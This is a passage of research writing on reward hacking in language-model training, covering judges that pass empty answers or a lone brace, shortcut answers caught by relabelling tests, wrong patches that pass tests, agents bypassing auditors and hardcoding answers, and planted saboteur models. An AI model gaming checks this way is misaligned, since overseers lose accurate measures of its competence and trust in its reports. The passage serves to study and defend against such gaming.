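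### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs happened on the hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On the easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no exploitation developed, even of patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 rewards a step. Exposure counts every reward equally, but GRPO gives a reward more weight when few other answers in its group earn one.

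Suppose the auditor accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses. The mean reward is $q$ and the sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$, so each accepted response has the advantage

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If an empty answer is the only accepted response in its group, $q = 1/8$ and its advantage is 2.47. If five correct answers are also accepted, $q = 6/8$ and its advantage is only 0.54. (The standard deviation here divides by seven. The earlier GRPO example divided by eight, which gives slightly larger advantages.) Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted empty answer carries about 2.6 times as much weight on a hard problem as on an easy one. The judges accepted 14.7% of the empty answers on both sets, so they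 were no more lenient on the hard problems.

The rejected copies of an empty answer matter too, because they get negative advantages. A pattern gains on average only if the auditor accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a second score,

$$\frac{p\,(f - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}},$$

where $p$ is the propensity, $f$ the false-pass rate for that pattern and $q_0$ the share of the starting model's responses that the judge accepts. The invented answer with $f = 0.61$ has a clearly positive score on hard problems with $q_0 = 0.20$. On easy problems with $q_0 = 0.64$ its score is slightly negative, and training should make it rarer. This score ranked all 12 winners first as well, and it was better than exposure at telling which patterns would stay flat.

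The comparison doesn't isolate difficulty, because the two sets of problems also differed in their sources. Still, the effect appeared in 7 of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, and no pair showed the reverse. Coding experiments in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gave a consistent result. Hacking became dominant earlier when training moved from easy to difficult prompts than under many other orders. Deng et al. suggest that this order groups the difficult prompts late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with an exploit the model has already found.

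### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting model, so it predicts which exploit the model will find first but not which ones will come later. In four two-pattern runs, the pattern the model didn't exploit first had the higher false-pass rate. In three of those runs, that pattern became common later and had replaced the first one by step 300.

The condition for gaining explains why. At the start, the auditor accepts both patterns in the invented case much more often than an average response to a hard problem, and the more common one collects rewards faster. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches its own 61%. The second pattern, which the auditor accepts 90% of the time, still beats that average, so it can spread if the model still writes it. In one of the four runs, the model had stopped writing it by then, and the first pattern remained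 the most common. An evaluator should therefore not ignore a flaw with a high false-pass rate and a modest exposure just because the model will reach another flaw first.

### More accurate judges are not always safer

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to mark mathematics better. On a fixed set of answers, the share of correct answers it passed rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its passes that were right rose from 68% to 73%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with this judge, using it only for answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's marks for the same model did not. The judge was passing single symbols and long stretches of gibberish. Nothing like this happened with the original judge, and the best model trained with the original averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6% with the fine-tuned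 judge.

Huang and colleagues suspected that their model was too weak to exploit the original judge, which also accepted many empty answers in their tests. Lyu and colleagues checked this more closely by training the same starting models against both judges. The fine-tuned judge marked ordinary answers more accurately than the original (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three seeds. They exploited the original judge in one seed, the only one in which its top exposure had exceeded 1.92.

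A more accurate judge can still be harder to fool. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against off-the-shelf judges that were given no reference answer. Across 12 model-judge pairs, judges that better separated right from wrong answers at the start were fooled less during training (rank correlation −0.69, with a wide interval of −0.94 to −0.14). Late in training, a 1.5B Qwen judge accepted 99% of the smaller model's wrong answers, a 3B judge 86% and a 7B judge 47%.

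The results probably differ because the exploits differed. In Wang's runs, the accepted answers were complete, fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic mistake. One added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. An ordinary accuracy test measures this weakness because it contains plenty of similar mistakes, but it contains few or no lone braces. Zhao and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, since Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human markers almost as well as GPT-4o did but accepted empty answers more than four times as often. A judge can also be both accurate and good at rejecting empty answers. In Lyu and colleagues' test, xVerify, which returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning, had an accuracy of 0.985, accepted each empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and survived all its runs.

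### Exploits that were on nobody's list

An audit based on the 14 patterns would have missed Wang's fluent mistakes. It would also have missed the formatting style in Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played*. Su found that style by accident while comparing reward mixtures and reported it in April 2026. One of the 16 runs behaved strangely. In that run, Qwen3-4B, trained only on HotpotQA questions with a GPT-4o judge, stayed near its baseline for about 400 steps. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had never trained on, then climbed from about 5% to about 95%.

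At the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the model's answers correct on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. Su doesn't explain why this is so far below the training curve. A simple search found the reference answer in 6.7% of the responses, compared with 8.0% before training. About 85% of the answers the judge passed did not contain the reference answer. SimpleQA was new to the model, but it was not an independent check because GPT-4o was the judge there too.

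Su ruled out a noisy judge by having GPT-4o mark the same responses five times, which gave scores between 32% and 34%. In Su's reformatting test, adding only headers and bullet points raised the untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA from 5.3% to 17.3%. The judge's bias existed before training, and running this test then would have found it. Su later switched to a five-line judge prompt that asked only whether two answers meant the same, and saw no more hacking in many further runs. That is encouraging, but the hacking had appeared in only one of 16 runs with the old judge.

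An auditor can find these weak points without a list by sampling the model itself. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) did this for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed a much larger set. This share predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

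But the leak didn't grow over 400 steps of training. About 15% of rewarded programs failed the larger tests at both the start and the end, and a model trained on the larger tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new tasks. By Zhang's count, roughly half of the false passes were actually wrong programs, and most of the rest came from faults in the larger tests. The wrong programs also varied, and the 55 from the task with the most persistent leak were all different and looked like genuine attempts. Training can reinforce a single brace that works on most problems much more easily than scattered bugs in genuine attempts. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training could give different results.

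### What to check before training

These results suggest an audit that takes little compute compared with a training run. Lyu and colleagues' own audits took about 12 hours on one modest graphics card.

1. **Use the exact starting model and auditor.** Both factors of exposure depend on details. Run the audit after the last round of fine-tuning, with the same judge prompt and settings that training will use, and look for cheating in the fine-tuning data with something other than the tests that selected it.

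2. **Collect bad answers.** Start with the published empty answers. For rule-based checkers, Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generates wrong answers automatically and compares the checker's verdicts with those of a stricter one. For judges, also restyle some ordinary wrong answers without changing their content, as Su did.

3. **Measure the false-pass rate of each exact answer.** Lyu and colleagues tried each one on 471 problems. If the auditor accepts none, its false-pass rate is probably below about 0.6%. Averages over a type of answer are not enough, because a single string's rate could differ from the average for its type by as much as 67 percentage points.

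4. **Sample the model on hard training prompts.** Sixteen responses to each of 250 prompts make 4,000. A pattern that never appears among them probably has a propensity below 0.075%, which at 256 responses a step means fewer than 0.2 rewards.

5. **Have an independent check mark some of the accepted responses.** This can reveal fluent mistakes and styles that no list contains. Sort the false passes by what they have in common, since a repeated trick is more worrying than a scatter of unrelated errors.

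6. **Rank the patterns and write down the prediction.** Calculate exposure and the score that allows for $q_0$. Repair the top pattern, recalculate, and continue until nothing left has a worrying exposure. (How to repair a weak test suite is a matter for the design of the checks.)

The 1.92 rewards per step figure comes from one small model, one batch size and 300 steps, so it is a poor safety limit for any other set-up. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could still take longer to hack in half its responses. The learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt all changed how long this took.

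A developer can use small trial runs to compare training plans. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6B model and used it to predict when a 4B model would reach that halfway point under eight new plans. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each plan. They then used the simulator to choose four prompt orders, which in real training delayed the halfway point by an average of 96.6% relative to four standard orders.

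## Writing checks that only the real behaviour can satisfy

Whoever designs a check can start by identifying the easiest output that would pass and asking whether a model needs the competence to produce it. In the format run of the arithmetic experiment, the easiest passing output was a pair of tags with anything between them, so a model could pass every time without doing any arithmetic. Exposure gives an estimate of how soon a model in training will reach such an output, but it is better to design the check so that the output fails.

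Few checks can rule out cheating altogether. A more realistic aim is to make cheating at least as much work as the task. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set this standard in *SWE-Marathon*, their benchmark of very long programming projects. Cheating can otherwise take far less work. The exploit attempts they recorded used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task.

### Formats, answers, tests and rubrics

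Format rules are usually the easiest to satisfy. Ray built a deliberately lax checker for tool calls, the structured requests through which a model operates other software, then added requirements one at a time. When it checked only for the required fields, it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Requiring the right tool name reduced that to 374, and checking the values in the fields reduced it to 187. Three stricter format rules removed the rest. Checking the values made the largest difference, as one would expect, because a model can fill in every field without understanding the request but will rarely get the values right.

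Zero false passes can be misleading. When Ray ran 80 wrong calls through an existing open-source validator, the validator accepted none, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

Answer matching is stronger, since the model has to produce the right value, although it can still guess when there are few possible answers. Much depends on how close an answer has to be. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers for mathematics, one of which accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference answer $g$. An answer that is off by one falls inside that margin when

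$$1 \le 0.0001\,g,$$

which means from 10,000 upwards. The checker duly rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 that it could read and accepted every one from there on. Whole numbers need an exact comparison.

The checkers could also reject correct answers because of how they were typed. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning, and the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten versions. In the default configuration of math-verify, a widely used library, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrong rejections, and a full stop after the answer could itself cause one. A good checker would therefore standardise an answer's formatting before comparing its value strictly.

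If a model can see the tests for a program, the easiest way to pass them is to look up the expected outputs. Ray gave 20 small programs, 16 of them wrong, to a checker that ran only visible tests and also counted printed text as a result. The checker passed all 20. A stricter checker with hidden tests rejected the 16 wrong programs and still passed the four right ones. Ray wrote the wrong programs to exploit the first checker's faults, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

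Rubrics, the lists of criteria that a judge checks, are harder to get right. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorted 53,447 cases in which a training judge had wrongly credited a criterion. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in the other 29%, the answer was merely on the right topic or mentioned a related idea. A stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting multi-part criteria and requiring exact claims should remove some of these ways to earn credit without meeting the criterion.

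Even a better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After training with the stronger judge, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more points, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, and most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for including something. Adding more claims was probably an easy way to score, so a rubric also needs criteria that answers with false or irrelevant claims will fail.

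Having a language model write the rubric doesn't solve this. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested generated rubrics on tasks that nobody can complete from the evidence supplied, and attacked each rubric with answers designed to exploit it. On a selected set of 45 tasks, the attacks succeeded at least 36% of the time against every model's rubrics, but never against rubrics that followed a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how success is verified. For one model, three ways of verifying it gave 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% on the same rubrics, attacks and scores.

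### Isomorphic Perturbation Testing

Some tasks have many correct answers that look nothing alike, so an auditor has to run an answer instead of comparing its text with a reference. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied such a task in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. A model reads descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and must write a general logical rule that explains the directions. The usual auditor passes any answer that picks out all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, so the easiest way to pass is to list the eastbound trains.

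Here is a small invented problem:

| Train | Its car | Direction | Names after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0, red and short | East | t8, c8 |
| train1 | car1, blue and long | West | t3, c3 |
| train2 | car2, red and long | East | t6, c6 |
| train3 | car3, green and short | West | t1, c1 |

Isomorphic Perturbation Testing audits the same answer twice, the second time on a problem with the same logical structure but different names:

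1. Give the model the original problem and collect one answer.
2. Run that answer on the original trains.
3. Rename every train and every car, leaving the colours, lengths and directions alone.
4. Run the same answer, unchanged, on the renamed trains.
5. Count the answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original trains and failed on the renamed ones.

| The model's answer | Original trains | Renamed trains | Result |
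|---|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Pass | Pass | Real rule |
| train0 and train2 are eastbound | Pass | Fail | Shortcut |
| A train is eastbound if it has car0 or car2 | Pass | Fail | Shortcut |
| A train is eastbound if it has a short car | Fail | Fail | Honest mistake |

The rule about red cars contains no names, so renaming can't affect it. The list refers to train0, but no train has that name after the renaming, so the list picks out no eastbound trains. The answer about car0 and car2 is written as a rule but is really a list, which is why the test renames the cars too. Helff and colleagues found both kinds of list in the models' answers.

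A wrong rule that uses no names gets the same verdict before and after relabelling, so the test doesn't flag honest mistakes as shortcuts. Comparing a weak auditor with a strong one often does flag them, because weak tests also pass honest programs with bugs, as they did in EleutherAI's experiments. Relabelling would miss a model that listed the eastbound trains by their full descriptions instead of their names, because that list would pass both times. New trains that follow the same hidden rule would be a better test for this.

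Helff and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 problems, divided equally into four levels of difficulty. An answer counted as solving a problem only if it also passed on the renamed trains. These are some of the results:

| Model | Hard problems solved | Shortcuts on 250 hard problems | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
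| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The usual auditor would have given GPT-5 nano a pass rate of about 77% on the hard problems, although the model had solved 3% of them. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more real solutions but also took more shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in eight models that, as far as the researchers know, never had RLVR training. They conclude that the behaviour is specific to models with such training. But RLVR doesn't always produce it, since OLMo-3 32B and a 7B version also had RLVR and took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13. The researchers could only presume how OpenAI's models were trained.

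Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7B Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the auditor that supplied the reward. With the usual auditor, the rewards on original and renamed trains rose together until about step 250. The reward on the original trains then kept rising while the reward on the renamed trains levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. When the reward came from the renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. This is a single pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but relabelling is a very easy defence to try wherever names are irrelevant to the task.

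### Wrong patches that pass their tests

Software has no equally simple transformation that leaves every correct program working and breaks every shortcut. Auditors usually rely on tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often those tests accept a wrong solution. The main audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. An attacker model saw each report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution (the developers' fix). It had to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug.

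Rajan ran the patches and compared each passing patch with the reference, first by text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently. The comparison lowered the number of hackable tasks from 14 (28.6%) in the first version of the audit, from June 2026, to 11 (22.4%) in the November version. On the three tasks removed, the attacker had written the correct fix.

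That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches for 57.8% of the tasks on average over three runs, or 32.0% when it saw none of the reference. A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Different behaviour is also not always wrong, because a bug can have several valid fixes. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so the rates for the whole benchmark could be quite different.

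Weak tests have already let wrong patches into training data. Rajan examined 873 patches from an open coding model's training data, all of which had passed their tests. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong, and other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%.

The obvious fix is to add tests that catch the wrong patches, and Rajan automated this with a loop. A model writes a test aimed at a particular wrong patch. If the reference solution fails the test, the loop discards the test and has the model write another. Once the reference solution passes, a judge decides whether the test blocks the wrong patch.

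Of the 105 generated tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. Rajan examined six faulty tests and found mistakes such as a wrong import or an expectation that contradicted the function's documentation. If no one had run these tests on the reference solution, they would have rejected correct work and, in training, penalized it.

A useful test must also fail on the wrong patch, and the judge was poor at predicting whether a test would. Even in the runs that tried tests on the reference first, 16 of the 42 "blocks" verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code were wrong, because the wrong patch also passed the test. In a run without that step, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the code confirmed only one. Rajan later required every test to pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch when run. This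 produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the coding model's training data.

A new test should also demand only what the task asks for. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for each passing solution after an agent had read it. They kept tests that the reference solution passed, and a second model threw out any that went beyond the task description. The remaining tests rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%) on five coding benchmarks. Reading the solutions first seems to have mattered, because on three of the benchmarks a rival method that strengthens tests in advance caught only 9.9% of the solutions this audit rejected.

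The 34.4% depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing solutions. Rajan checked 1,344 passing solutions from the DeepSWE leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Rajan's initial comparison gave a figure much closer to 43.5%, with 542 solutions (40%) behaving differently from the reference on a stated requirement. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of those were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12. The two audits also covered different models and solutions. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound, and 43.5% may well be too high, but neither audit had people label the solutions.

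### Held-out tests compared with judges

Developers often hold back some tests to catch programs that memorise the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared this method with two others: recording changes to the test files and using language models to judge the final code. The comparison used 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent could read and edit the visible tests, while the researchers held back up to 30% of the tests for each problem. People reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

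The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Fourteen of their submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were hacks, and three were heuristics, partial solutions that happened to work on many of the test inputs. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. So failing a held-out test is a reason to look at the code but doesn't prove cheating.

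Passing the held-out tests didn't prove competence either. Three heuristics from Claude Code passed every visible and held-out test because the held-out tests were a random sample of the same incomplete suite and had the same gaps. Held-out tests are good at catching memorised answers, but not mistakes that no test in the suite covers. Adding tests for the missing cases would help more than holding out a larger share of the old ones.

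The judges did better. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution by Codex or Claude Code and missed no hack that the reviewers knew of. But there were only 12 hacks to find, and people checked few of the submissions that no method had flagged. Gabor and colleagues also note that judges do worse on larger codebases.

Monitoring the test files was the least informative method here. Gemini CLI deleted the test script several times, but its solution was correct every time, and it seems to have been tidying up. Monitoring also can't detect a program with the expected answers written into it. It still makes sense as an addition to the other two methods, because it takes few resources and catches direct tampering.

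### Layered defences in SWE-Marathon

Agents in SWE-Marathon work for hours on projects such as rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, in another programming language. They can alter files and build tools, and on most tasks they can use the internet, so hidden tests alone would leave many ways to cheat. Desai and colleagues added defences at several points:

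- **Before release**, agents tried to cheat on each task, and the researchers repaired what they found. This removed 12 exploits.
- **During a run**, some tasks block internet access, which stops agents from downloading an existing solution.
- **At scoring**, the auditor runs hidden tests and looks for altered tools, altered test files and forbidden copies of the original software. For some applications, an agent also tries out the finished product through its interface.

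Across 1,300 trials, agents took at least one step towards an exploit in 13.8% and submitted a clear bypass of the auditor in 132 (10.2%). None of the 132 earned a reward. The rate of submitted bypasses ranged from 26.0% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and zero for MiniMax M2.7.

In one trial, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to write code that recognises invalid programs, but it wrote code that recognised the visible test cases instead. The auditor rebuilt its tests from the official specification before scoring, so the memorised cases no longer matched. Like renaming the trains, rebuilding the tests works because the shortcut relied on details that a correct solution doesn't need.

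None of the 132 bypasses earned a reward, which is a good result, but Desai and colleagues counted a bypass as caught whenever its reward was zero, so the total may include submissions that would have failed the ordinary tests anyway. The count would also miss any successful bypass that left no visible trace, because a judge identified the bypasses from logs and submitted files. A known-bad control, meaning a model known to lack the competence, would help because every pass it gets is false, whether or not it leaves a trace.

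Blocking deliberate bypasses also doesn't make every pass genuine. Yao and colleagues examined 28 passing trials on two SWE-Marathon tasks and rejected 15 of them for breaking the task's requirements. Most of those 15 could be ordinary incomplete work, which defences against tampering aren't designed to catch.

### When stricter checks reject good work

Every added requirement can also rule out a valid solution that its author didn't think of. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, where they used three models to repair auditors. A hacker looks for a way to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the auditor to block it, and a solver tries the task honestly to check that the new auditor still accepts a real solution.

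On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, the loop reduced a stronger hacker's success rate from 39.2% to 16.7%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. One repaired auditor compared a program's intermediate calculations with those of the reference, which blocked a hack but also rejected solutions that used a legitimate variation of the method. Some of the other honest attempts that no longer passed may have contained mistakes that the old tests had missed.

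The repairs did far more harm on KernelBench, a benchmark of fast programs for graphics processors. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues tested each repair only on the reference solution and left out the solver. The final auditor blocked every attack but also rejected every honest solution from two strong models. Its defences had disabled a standard way of loading code that the honest solutions needed and the reference never used. After the fixer relaxed two of the defences, the auditor accepted 98% of one model's honest solutions and 92% of the other's, and still blocked every attack.

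A new check should therefore accept the reference solution and also several other correct solutions that work in different ways. The examples that a fixer learns from need screening too, because a hacker sometimes solves the task by accident. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a judge separates real solutions from hacks before the fixer sees them, so that the fixer doesn't try to block correct work.

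Hidden tests can also be wrong from the start. Nine of the EvilGenie problems had tests that contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex wrote the expected answers into its code on four of those nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. Faulty tests can encourage the cheating they should detect, because they can make it impossible to pass honestly. They are common in established benchmarks. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

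### Reusing a hidden test

A hidden test also loses value each time someone acts on its result. Suppose a developer runs 20 checkpoints on the same 100 hidden tasks and keeps the best one. If every checkpoint really solves half of such tasks, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or five percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores will then average about 59%. On new tasks, the chosen checkpoint would fall back to about 50%. Checkpoints from a single training run tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would usually be smaller.

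Luck is the easier problem because adding tasks reduces it, but more tasks with the same flaw won't expose a checkpoint that has learned a shortcut. If the developer adjusts the training data or the prompt after each result, the hidden tests gradually become a training signal, even though the model never sees them.

A developer can limit this by using one set of hidden tests to choose checkpoints and keeping a separate set, preferably written by different people, for a single final measurement. If that result leads to more training, the next candidate needs new tests.

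## Testing the auditor on models whose competence is known

A carefully written check can still contain a bug, or reject good work for a reason nobody thought of. To find out, an evaluator can run the complete audit on models whose competence they already know. Four kinds of model are useful, because each can expose a different fault:

| Control | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
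| A competent model | Pass | The auditor rejects good work |
| An untrained model | Fail | The auditor passes ordinary bad work |
| A model built to game this kind of check | Fail | The auditor passes the bad work that training would reward |
| A benign model that behaves differently | Pass | The auditor reacts to unfamiliar behaviour, good or bad |

The evaluator can estimate the true-pass rate $s$ from the controls that should pass and the false-pass rate $f$ from those that should fail, then use both in the formula for correcting a pass rate. Separate estimates for each control are useful because $f$ can be far higher for a hacked model than for an untrained one.

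The evaluator should write down the acceptance rule before seeing any results. It might require the auditor to pass at least 90% of the outputs from each competent control and at most 1% from each incompetent one. Confirming the second requirement takes about 300 outputs from each incompetent control with no false passes, by the surgeons' $3/n$ approximation. Someone else should label the models with codes, so that whoever audits them or interprets the results doesn't know which is which. If the auditor meets the rule, the evaluator should repeat the test, preferably with newly trained controls, in case the first result was luck.

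### Two gates for a word game

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, from August 2026, works through most of these steps on a small scale. In Wordle, a player has six guesses at a secret word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to play Wordle with a list of 156 words, and wanted a flawed score that a model could learn to exploit. All the candidate scores awarded points for coloured tiles. The researcher checked them against an independent graded score, which gives more credit for solving the word in fewer guesses.

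The first gate tested each flawed score before any model trained on it. A competent model and a random guesser played the same 150 words. The competent model had to earn at least 1.5 times as many points as the random guesser, and the points had to correlate with the graded score at 0.30 or higher.

| Tiles that earn points | Competent model's points relative to random | Correlation with graded score | Gate |
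|---|---|---|---|
| Green worth twice as much as yellow | 2.41 | 0.75 | Pass |
| Green and yellow worth the same | 1.91 | 0.72 | Pass |
| Yellow worth more than green | 1.72 | 0.67 | Pass |
| Yellow only | 0.79 | −0.16 | Fail |

The researcher had included the yellow-only score because it ought to fail, and a gate that passed it would have been useless. But passing this gate doesn't make a score safe to train on. The score that favours yellow tiles passed, and every hacked model in the project later exploited it. Neither the competent model nor the random guesser was trying to exploit the score, so the gate couldn't measure what would happen when a model tried to.

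The second gate therefore tested the trained model. The trained model and its ancestor, the model from which training started, played the same 200 words. The researcher certified the trained model as hacked if its flawed score was higher than the ancestor's and its graded score was lower.

### Seven runs without a hacked model

At first the researcher hoped that GRPO would produce a hacked model unaided. Over seven runs, the researcher made the reward progressively easier to exploit, but none of the resulting models met the second gate's definition. Two of the early runs produced better players, which solved 66.5% and 68.0% of games, compared with 57.5% for the ancestor.

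The incentive to cheat was small in those runs. With points averaged over the guesses in a game, a player that chased tiles could earn only about 0.03 to 0.04 more than one that tried to solve the word. Summing the points instead rewarded longer games and, combined with the yellow-heavy score, raised the advantage to about 1.2. In the first run with that reward, games lengthened to the maximum of six guesses late in training but fell back to 3.75 guesses by the end. The researcher then removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and hacking still didn't last.

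EleutherAI had similar trouble with a larger set-up of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. The group found hacking harder to elicit than expected, and suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. So if a developer trains a model, sees no hacking and concludes that the auditor works, the auditor may never have had to reject a model that hacks.

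### A success that disappeared

The researcher eventually built hacked models by fine-tuning on games played by a script that chased yellow tiles. The first one to pass the second gate solved only 12.5% of its games, so any check on the solve rate would have caught it. For a harder test, the researcher changed the script to chase tiles for four guesses and then play normally. The model trained on these games also passed the second gate. It solved 76.7% of its words, and its graded score was 0.051 below the ancestor's.

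Then the researcher noticed that the models hadn't been playing the same words. The program drew secret words and guesses from one stream of random numbers, so a model that took more guesses changed which words came next. The model's weights had also been lost when a storage drive filled up, so it had to be retrained. When the models played the same words, the graded scores of two retrained versions differed from the ancestor's by −0.002 and +0.002. The original drop had been noise, and the researcher withdrew the certification.

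This is sometimes called the winner's curse, and the same luck inflates the score of the best of many checkpoints on one hidden test. Repeating the test exposes it with fairly little effort, but the test might not have been repeated here if the drive hadn't been full.

The strongest hacked model came from a script that switched to normal play about half a guess later. It solved 64.5% of games, compared with the ancestor's 53.0%, so a filter on solve rate would have selected it, but its graded score was lower (0.207 compared with 0.245). An auditor that counts guesses should reject it, which makes it a good known-bad control.

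The fall of 0.038 calls for some caution because it is smaller than the 0.051 that vanished. The comparison was less noisy, since both models played the same words, but it still covers only one trained model. An accidental rerun gave identical results, which confirms that the recipe is reproducible but doesn't show whether another seed would have the same effect.

### What the benign controls ruled out

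The researcher also tried to detect hacked models from the competent model's old game logs, without running the new model. One candidate signal was the effective sample size, roughly the share of the 2,000 logged games that remain useful for estimating the new model's score. It was 0.00 for all three hacked models tested and 0.64 for a benign model trained with slightly different settings, so it appeared to be a perfect detector on those four models.

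Two additional controls showed that the signal was unreliable. It flagged a benign model that had been trained further in honest play, whose effective sample size was 0.03, below the researcher's preset limit of 0.05, even though the model's graded score had roughly doubled. It did not flag a model that had become worse at everything, whose effective sample size was 0.12. The signal was measuring how far a model had moved from the old one, in either direction.

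For a fairer comparison, the researcher adjusted a benign model until it was about as far from the old model as the strongest hacked one. None of six signals then passed a test for being specific to hacking, which was also set in advance. The share of guesses that the old model would almost never have made did separate the groups. It was at most 0.05 for benign models and at least 0.15 for hacked ones. The researcher treats this measure only as a candidate, because nobody has yet tried it on a hacked model that uses only familiar words or a benign one that favors unusual words.

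### A blind audit of three saboteurs

Some audits examine a model's general conduct instead of marking its answers, so their controls are complete models with a planted fault. For a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a known objective so that there would be clear criteria for judging the auditors' conclusions.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing its Claude models. They trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide the sabotage. Two benign versions served as controls. An automated auditor called Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to examine the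 results.

The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Five models is a small test, and coin tosses would classify all five correctly one time in 32. But the researcher had found explicit sabotage by all three saboteurs, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

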